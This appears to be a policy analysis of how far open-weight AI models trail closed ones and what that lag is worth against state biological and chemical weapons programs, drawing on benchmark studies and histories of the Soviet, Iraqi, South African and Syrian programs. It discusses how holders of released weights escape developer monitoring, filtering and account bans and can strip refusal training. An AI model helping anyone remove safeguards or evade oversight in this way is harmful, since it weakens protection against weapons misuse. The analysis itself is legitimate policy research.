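# What a months-long lag between open and closed AI models is worth against state weapons programs

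## Open and closed models, state weapons programs and the question of time

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The strongest models have usually been closed, with open-weight models of similar ability following some months later. A government that wants biological or chemical weapons can download those later models like anyone else, which raises the question of how much protection the delay provides.

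The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that leading open-weight models of 2026 had about the same hacking skill as closed models released four to seven months earlier. North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, according to a U.S. government assessment that Radio Free Asia covered in *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). A seven-month lag is about one percent of sixty years, which makes it seem worth very little, but the ratio is a little misleading because a program's age doesn't show how much work is left or whether an AI model could speed up that work.

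### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it turns a request into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access to a model. The first is a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself, followed by models that users reach through an app, models that outside software can query, and models that customers can train further through the developer's service. Models at these four levels are usually called "closed". The other three levels let users download the weights, and they differ in whether the developer also publishes its training code and data and in what the license permits. Most releases that companies advertise as open source include the weights but not the training data, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

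Licenses do not offer much protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the license terms explicitly prohibited. A weapons program that already violates a treaty is unlikely to comply with a software license.

"Frontier" means the most capable models at a given date. The public frontier excludes models that laboratories have built but not released, so a lag calculated from public release dates starts when outsiders could first use a closed model, which may be some time after its developer could. Open-weight models can also be frontier models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, applies the term to open-weight models that approach or match the best available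 in the areas that matter for risk.

When somebody uses a closed model, the request travels to computers that the developer controls. The developer can log the request, run automatic filters over it and the answer, tighten those filters after a failure, close the customer's account, or withdraw the model. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so the developer receives no requests to log and has no account to close. AISI's evaluators note that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer permanently loses when it releases a model openly.

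Only the safeguards trained into the weights survive. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better. Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable current defenses, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but they warn against relying on it alone.

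A company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again, which is why Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for many casual users, but a motivated user will look for a copy elsewhere or will already have one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

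For a state program, this means that the lag is temporary and can't be restored once it ends. Until an open-weight model reaches a given level, a program that wants that level of help from a commercial model has to go through a company, which has at least a chance of noticing. Afterwards the program has that help permanently and in private. The privacy may matter as much as the capability. AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital would value this for protecting patient records, and a secret laboratory would value it for keeping its staff's questions out of a company's logs.

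### State programs and small groups

A state weapons program is a government effort with staff, a budget, secrecy and a military customer. Meeting that customer's needs is harder than carrying out a single attack, because an army generally wants a weapon it can produce repeatedly, store, and rely on in its plans. The U.S. State Department says North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, a description that covers most of what separates a state program from a few scientists with bad intentions.

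Two treaties outlaw biological and chemical weapons programs. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and never to help anyone else get them. According to UNODA, the ban also covers equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans development, production, stockpiling and use, and it obliges members to destroy any stocks and production facilities, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* by the OPCW, the treaty's enforcement body.

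The chemical and biological weapons treaties contain similar prohibitions, but only the chemical treaty provides for inspections. Its members declare their holdings and accept checks on certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients. A member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the other member has no right to refuse. The biological treaty provides no way to verify compliance. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed this gap among the treaty's weaknesses. A member that suspects a violation can ask the Security Council to investigate. According to CBW Events, which tracks the diplomacy, members set up a working group in 2022 that has compliance and verification on its agenda and scheduled its ninth session for August 2026.

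A state can belong to both treaties and still run a weapons program. The U.S. State Department's compliance report (2025) has sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the biological convention. The department's 2022 report found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold their commitments under the chemical convention, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022). The 2025 report also alleges that China's military uses AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications (The Washington Times, 2025). These are all one government's assessments, mostly of its rivals, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. Even so, they make it hard to treat state interest in these weapons as hypothetical.

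Much of the public discussion of AI and weapons concerns small non-state groups or lone individuals rather than states. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. One difference between a state and a novice is resources. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They note that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A government can choose to join that category, which a small group usually cannot do. A small group may still benefit if a capable team strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the altered version.

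State weapons programs can also withstand longer delays than clandestine groups. A ministry can fund a project through several failures and a change of leadership. A clandestine group has to worry about arrests, quarrels and money, so a delay of half a year may end it.

The value of a lag probably depends most on how much an actor needs outside help. A small group without trained scientists might have only the model for advice, so late access could hold up all its work. A state has its own specialists, can train more, and may be able to get models by other routes, including theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

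All of this makes a lag look less important for states than for small groups, but good advice is worth more to somebody who can act on it. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center judge in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* that the need for laboratories, trained people, specialized equipment and suppliers remains a real barrier to misuse, though a weakening one. A state program already has many of these things. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes a roundtable of more than 50 experts, who said that general-purpose models lower the barrier for less skilled users and that specialized design tools may let sophisticated actors attempt more. Some participants cautioned that hands-on skill and the variability of biological experiments still limit both effects. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still debated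 whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or beginners.

### Three questions about time

Arguments about open models and state programs tend to run together three quantities that need separate answers.

- **How long is the lag?** The lag, L for short, is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.
- **How much does the lag delay a given program?** This is the program delay, D: how much later the program finishes because it uses lagging models.
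- **How much of the lag could a policy preserve?** The relevant figure is the added lag, meaning the extra months that exist because of the policy and would not exist without it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain level in January and an open-weight model reaches it in July, so that L is six months. A government laboratory that relies on open-weight models has to wait until July for that level of help. If the laboratory would have spent those six months waiting for builders to finish a facility, and could not have used the model during that time, the program finishes on the same day as it would have without the lag, and D is zero. If its staff were stuck on exactly the problem that the model helps with, and had nothing else useful to do, D could be close to six months. Now suppose that regulators persuade the open-weight developer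 to withhold the weights until September. Their policy has added two months to the lag, since the first six would have existed anyway. If a developer in another country publishes an equivalent model in July, the policy has added nothing to the lag.

Confusing these quantities leads to bad arguments on both sides. It is a mistake to conclude that restricting open models gains seven months because they are seven months behind, since that credits the policy with the whole lag. Nor is the lag irrelevant just because these programs take decades, as a program's length doesn't determine how much the lag delays it.

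The quality of the evidence also varies greatly between these quantities. Anyone with access to the models and a good set of tests can estimate L. Estimating the added lag means guessing how developers in several countries will behave. D is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what is holding up a secret program at a given time. Data on how states use AI in this area is often classified, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and legal limits lead researchers to use harmless stand-in tasks. Any estimate of D therefore has to rely on the history of earlier programs and on reasoning about how projects get delayed.

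### Two intuitions

One view is that a lag of months is trivial for a state weapons program. A state that has kept a program going for decades can wait for the next open-weight model, and once it has downloaded the model it can keep it forever. Its main obstacles are likely to be physical and organizational, and its own scientists can supply some of the information a model would provide. On this view, restrictions justified by the lag cause a certain loss of research and innovation in exchange for a delay that nobody could detect.

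The opposing view is that a lag of months matters because AI can change a great deal in that time. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. A program six months behind at such a moment could be working with a substantially weaker tool, and if the best models keep improving, it stays behind even as its own models improve. The lag also gives defenders a preparation window. AISI describes it as "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

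AISI's argument is about cybersecurity, and the institute warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Preparing for a biological or chemical attack can mean developing medicines or building up stockpiles, and four to seven months may not be enough time to do much of either.

Still, the two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the attacker's schedule and the other is mostly about the defender's. Even if D is zero, the preparation window could be worth having, because a vaccine team that gets a better model in January can start work in January, whatever the weapons program is doing. But defenders need to know what the new model makes possible. At a roundtable convened by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, one participant observed that the research then shaping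 policy on AI and biology had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. If understanding a model takes three years and the lag is well under one year, the open-weight version will be in circulation long before policymakers have good evidence about the closed model it matches.

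## How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put open-weight models anywhere from about two to about ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators tested different abilities and used different rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains its method in more detail than most. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag averaged four months.

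### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of physics questions with known answers. Any single benchmark is narrow, so Epoch combines results from many into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.

Epoch then works out the lag as follows:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
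2. It looks back through the models that have held the overall record, and finds the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counts the days since that date, which gives the lag for one day.
4. It averages the daily lags.

The measured lag depends a lot on how catching up is defined. ECI scores are estimates, and a slightly different mix of benchmark results would have produced slightly different scores. Epoch measures this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of results at random from the real ones, so that some turn up twice and others not at all, and recalculating every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older record holder in at least 5% of the recalculations.

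This rule is lenient because a model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. That is probably the better figure for estimating how long a weapons program would have to wait, because it measures the time until open-weight models have probably caught up, while the 5% rule measures only the time until it is hard to rule out that they have.

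Epoch calculates the capability gap by averaging the daily difference between the best score overall and the best open-weight score. The average gap is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A gap in points doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate, because the best score rises in jumps and the lead passes between several companies.

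The release of Kimi K2.6 shows how the capability gap differs from the lag. The Chinese company Moonshot released this open-weight model on April 20, 2026. It scores 151.6, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.7, so the capability gap was 6.1 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had come out 46 days earlier, but the lag was longer than that because Kimi K2.6 had not matched it. The first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

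The lag would probably be shorter under the 5% rule. Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by less than two points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. If the two models count as level, the lag starts no earlier than December 11, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the record, and is at most 130 days.

Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The capability gap grew by about a quarter, to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by three days. In general, the gap jumps whenever a closed developer releases a better model. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model.

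The date of measurement therefore matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. Other major releases had started further back: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model as of December. Release-day figures measure the lag at its shortest, whereas Epoch's average also covers the weeks between releases, when the lag grows.

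Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a similar figure from quite different data. METR, an evaluation group, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Mozilla found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length has been doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models is shorter, at 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in a little under a year, but growth rates over such short periods are an unreliable basis for a forecast.

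### Tests of hacking ability

Government institutes have measured the lag most closely in hacking, where it's fairly easy to check whether an attack has worked. AISI's 4-to-7-month estimate comes from two kinds of test that gave different results.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest require ten or more years in the field. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

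The longer figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. The 4-to-7-month lag applies only to the best open-weight model of the time.

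AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they contain no human defenders. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. In earlier internal tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies the same four-month lag that AISI found on its narrow tasks. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability, which also covers software engineering, science and mathematics, as level with that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

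AISI cautioned that its lag estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, had not repeated it when UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting web browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading closed models did so on about 20. The two institutes called these results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based only on the browser tasks.

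By autumn, open-weight models had closed most of that gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to compare Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. By then, the best closed model scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

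AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new ranges with stronger defenses. Claude Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so the lag was around five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### Why the estimates differ

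| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
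| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different measurement dates and different rules for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one. Developers can also skew the estimates by tuning a model to do well on public benchmarks, either by training it on similar tasks or by letting test questions slip into the training data. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and warns that its own estimate may therefore understate the lag.

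A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to reach a series of scores that closed models had already reached on the same benchmark. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Some of this difference may be an artifact of hosting, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. Some of the "private" benchmarks were also not fully private.

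The same pattern appears in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 42% and 78%. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Still, Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The private results are probably the better guide to what a weapons program would get, since it would use the model on its own problems rather than on questions from a published test.

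The gap also depends on the length of the task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often managed the early stages and then failed to carry its progress through the rest. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Two models that get 99% and 95% of steps right would look almost the same on a test of single steps, but on a task that requires 32 independent steps, the first would finish about 72% of the time and the second about 19%.

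The lag a state program faces therefore depends on how its staff use the model. Open-weight models are closest to the frontier on short tasks, such as answering separate questions from scientists who check the answers. A program that wanted a model to manage a long research project by itself would be further behind.

Repeated attempts can make up for some unreliability. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If one in ten is its true success rate, ten tries would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a long run on its ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. Repeated attempts only help, though, when it's easy to tell which one worked. A computer can check an attack on a simulated network immediately, but checking a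 suggestion in biology may take weeks in a laboratory.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All of these estimates concern the public frontier, but a developer can hold a model for months before releasing it. Epoch's dataset lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024 and released on April 16, 2025. That gap of nearly four months is as long as Epoch's average lag between open and closed models. The delay was much shorter for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which, according to Mantell and Stewart, went to selected partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13.

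If laboratories typically hold a model for a few months before release, open models could be at least twice as far behind the best internal models as they are behind released closed ones, but nobody outside the companies can measure this. A state cannot use an unreleased model unless it steals one, so the best released closed models are usually the right comparison for it. Internal models matter more for defenders, who could get a longer head start if a laboratory gave them access before release.

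Hostile users cannot make full use of the most capable public models, though. CAISI tested closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. An open-weight model that matches a six-month-old closed model may therefore be the first at that level to give a weapons program any help at all. When closed models reliably refuse a request, the program cannot get that help from them earlier, so the lag is how long it must wait for usable help from any model.

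### What is known about biology and chemistry

No evaluator seems to have published an estimate of the lag in months for biology or chemistry. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, with good reason. Developers have a strong commercial motive to improve their models at programming, which helps with hacking, and less motive to improve them at laboratory science. Some also leave hazardous biology out of the training data, which could make the lag longer in biology than in other fields.

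SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, came closest to a direct comparison when it tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. Both closed models were two months older than GLM-5.2, so "a few months" might refer to the difference in release dates rather than in ability. The article also gives no separate figure for biology, so the finding is consistent with a short lag there but doesn't establish one.

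CAISI's science tests are more precise but less relevant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. FrontierScience has harder questions in the same subjects. On the part CAISI used, which is based on science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. The standard error on each of these scores is about three points, so GLM-5.2's shortfall against GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

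These results suggest that open-weight models have almost no lag left in answering science exam questions, but they are much weaker evidence about research. Epoch AI found that a benchmark can hide large differences between models that score close to its maximum. GPT-5.5 looked similar to Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Models now score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond too. It also combines three sciences in one score, and it doesn't test whether a model can help somebody work out why an experiment failed.

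CAISI tested models on sensitive biology questions, recording whether they answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. The results are evidence about safeguards and don't show how large the lag is.

For now, anyone estimating the lag in biology or chemistry has to extrapolate from other fields and allow a wide margin of error. The lag could be close to zero for textbook knowledge. For help with difficult, multi-stage research, the nearest comparisons are the private benchmarks and long hacking tasks, which suggest a lag of five to ten months.

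### The likely range and its direction

For most purposes, a reasonable estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by four to seven months. The lag can fall to two or three months just after a strong open-weight release, and it may be eight to ten months on work that differs from public benchmarks. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gives a longer delay for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, but a state can afford better equipment.

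The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. Its May 2026 figures are slightly higher, at four months and 8 points, but 7 points is within the newer estimate's margin of error. The two averages are also hard to compare because one covers almost three years and the other five months. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since. In hacking, however, AISI found that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

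The lag seems to have stayed about the same since then. AISI judged in December that it had "broadly held" while open-weight models got better at hacking. Those models took roughly half a year to repeat most of the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

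## How long state programs took and what held them up

Iraq took almost 17 years to get from its first biological weapons laboratory to filled bombs and missile warheads, or about six counting from when its weapons program took up the work in earnest. Other state programs also have several possible starting dates, because a government may set up a small laboratory years before it issues a formal order, and may not provide serious money until years after that. The end date is just as unclear, because producing an agent, filling a weapon and having a stock that an army can rely on are separate steps.

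The U.S. State Department defines a state biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or retain agents for use as weapons. To judge whether a new tool could have saved a program time, it makes sense to count from leadership approval, since few people put much effort into the weapon before then. The most useful end point is the first weapon the state's forces could use. Both dates are often uncertain, and programs usually continued long after the first usable weapon.

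### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet program is the longest that has a detailed history. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two generations of it, one starting in the 1920s and the other around 1972.

The Red Army created a Military Chemical Agency in 1925, and its director, Yakov Fishman, soon set up a small biological laboratory in Moscow. In 1928 Fishman reported that biological warfare was feasible. The Revolutionary Military Council then issued a secret decree ordering offensive and defensive programs, and told the civilian health commissariat, which ran at least 35 research institutions, to help. Ten years later Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that Soviet forces were "fully prepared" to use chemical and biological weapons if an enemy used them first. The boast embarrassed the Kremlin, but doesn't prove that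 the army had reliable biological weapons.

Relocations and war disrupted the work in those years. The army's biological institute, formed in 1933, moved to a remote island in 1937 after a laboratory infection killed three people, including its deputy director. It moved to Saratov after Germany invaded in 1941, then to Kirov when German aircraft began bombing the cities around Stalingrad. The program's favored test site, an island in the Aral Sea, became fully operational in 1936, closed during the war and reopened only in the 1950s.

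Between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger program around genetic engineering, which was then very new. A top-secret 1971 edict made military biotechnology a high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while already violating its main provisions. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive program in 1992.

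According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. Estimates of its peak workforce run to tens of thousands. Nobody outside Russia can give a reliable budget, because all the official documents from the time remain classified.

The planners seem to have expected slow results. Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that massive military programs would let the country return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas thinks it was realistic to expect military gains from the new biological program by then. That implies the state was planning almost 15 years ahead, even though it already had four decades of experience.

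### Iraq's two programs

After the 2003 invasion, a U.S.-led team called the Iraq Survey Group interviewed detained officials, searched sites and read captured documents to work out what had happened to Iraq's weapons. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* and the chapters that follow it trace the biological program to Iraq's intelligence service in the early 1970s. The service started a laboratory in 1974, but the institute behind the work later closed. UN inspectors found no evidence of whether weapons work continued immediately afterwards (UNMOVIC, 2005).

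The head of Iraq's chemical weapons program expressed military interest in biological weapons in 1983, but a small biological group did not begin practical work until 1985. Iraq had biological weapons ready by January 1991, when Saddam Hussein authorized their use just before the Gulf War. It later declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, although the Iraq Survey Group was unsure of the number of bombs.

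Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 while hiding the program from inspectors. It kept its main biological plant, Al Hakam, and greatly expanded it between 1992 and 1994. In late 1995, with the economy in ruins, the regime gave up the program because its discovery would have made it harder to get UN sanctions lifted. The UN supervised the destruction of the program's facilities and equipment in 1996, but Iraq still had civilian facilities and equipment that it could have used to produce biological agents.

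Iraq's chemical program started slowly from 1960 to 1980, then expanded quickly after Iraq went to war with Iran. Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons by 1983. The Gulf War crippled the program. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq resumed production.

The group also estimated how quickly Iraq could have started again. In 2003 the country could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. A former Iraqi specialist estimated that nerve agents would have taken up to two years, if Iraq could import some of the ingredients. An elementary biological program might have taken a few weeks to a few months, though an effective production capability would have been very difficult to rebuild. Nobody tested these estimates. They also apply to a country that still employed people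 who had made such weapons before, and those people would have needed a model's advice less than beginners would.

### South Africa and Syria

South Africa's Project Coast was much smaller. The apartheid government started it in 1981 under the armed forces' medical service. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies that looked like private laboratories. The project seems to have had about 200 staff and cost around $10 million a year. The government shut it down in 1993, during the transition to majority rule, and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on it in 1998.

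Project Coast never produced a biological arsenal for the battlefield. Much of its work concerned poisons for covert killings and chemicals for crowd control, so it's hard to say whether the program failed or had a different goal. Making a few doses of poison for an intelligence service can take much less time than building a stockpile for an army.

Syria began its chemical program in the 1970s and was probably producing its own weapons by the 1980s. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. International investigators later blamed the government for further chemical attacks, so the program continued after it had formally ended. International efforts to deal with the remaining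 arsenal were still under way in September 2026, according to the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2026). Reliable figures for the program's staff and spending are lacking.

### How the choice of dates changes the durations

| Program | Start | First usable weapon | End | Start to weapon | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological, first generation | 1928 (decree) | 1938 (Voroshilov's claim) | About 1972 | 10 years | 44 years |
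| Soviet biological, second generation | 1971 (edict) | No firm date | 1992 | Unknown | 21 years |
| Iraq biological, from first laboratory | 1974 | By January 1991 | 1995 | Almost 17 years | 21 years |
| Iraq biological, from renewed effort | 1985 | By January 1991 | 1995 | About 6 years | 10 years |
| Iraq chemical, from early interest | 1960 | 1983 | 1991 | 23 years | 31 years |
| Iraq chemical, from wartime expansion | 1981 | 1983 | 1991 | 2 years | 10 years |
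| South Africa, Project Coast | 1981 | No battlefield biological weapon | 1993 | Not applicable | 12 years |
| Syria chemical | 1970s | 1980s | 2013–14 (formally) | Roughly 10 years | About 40 years |

Iraq's chemical program took 23 years to produce a usable weapon, or two years if counted from its expansion in 1981. A six-month lag is about 2% of the longer period and a quarter of the shorter one. The shorter figure is probably closer to what a determined government needed at the time, but it excludes the time Iraq had already spent training officers and chemists. Without them, the expansion would presumably have taken longer.

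The last column is weak evidence of how hard the weapons were to make. Syria kept its chemical weapons for decades after it first had them, and North Korea's sixty years of biological capability may also reflect keeping a capability rather than developing one.

### Seven kinds of delay

The delays in these programs came from political decisions, recruitment and organization, secrecy, tacit knowledge, industrial scale-up, military integration and outside interruption. An AI model mainly offers information and analysis, which would clearly have helped with only a few of these.

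Programs often had to wait for someone powerful to want them. The head of Iraq's chemical program first raised biological weapons in 1983, but work didn't begin until 1985. A persuasive feasibility study might have saved some of that time if doubts about feasibility caused the wait. But better information can also count against a program. By the late 1960s, some Soviet defense officials considered the biological program ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks the program's supporters won them over partly by falsely claiming that the United States had secretly moved its own program into companies and universities. Accurate intelligence would have weakened the supporters' case.

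Recruitment and organization caused problems that advice could hardly have fixed. Stalin's purges removed many able Soviet microbiologists in the late 1930s, including Fishman, the program's founder. The secret police arrested others to exploit their expertise cheaply, and made them work as prisoners. A model might have answered some questions in place of a missing colleague, but it could not have prevented the arrests. Iraq's problems were milder. The Iraq Survey Group found that poor policies and management had left the commission in charge of military industry in "almost complete disarray" in the early 1990s. Saddam's regime discouraged even loyal dissent, so good management advice might have had little effect.

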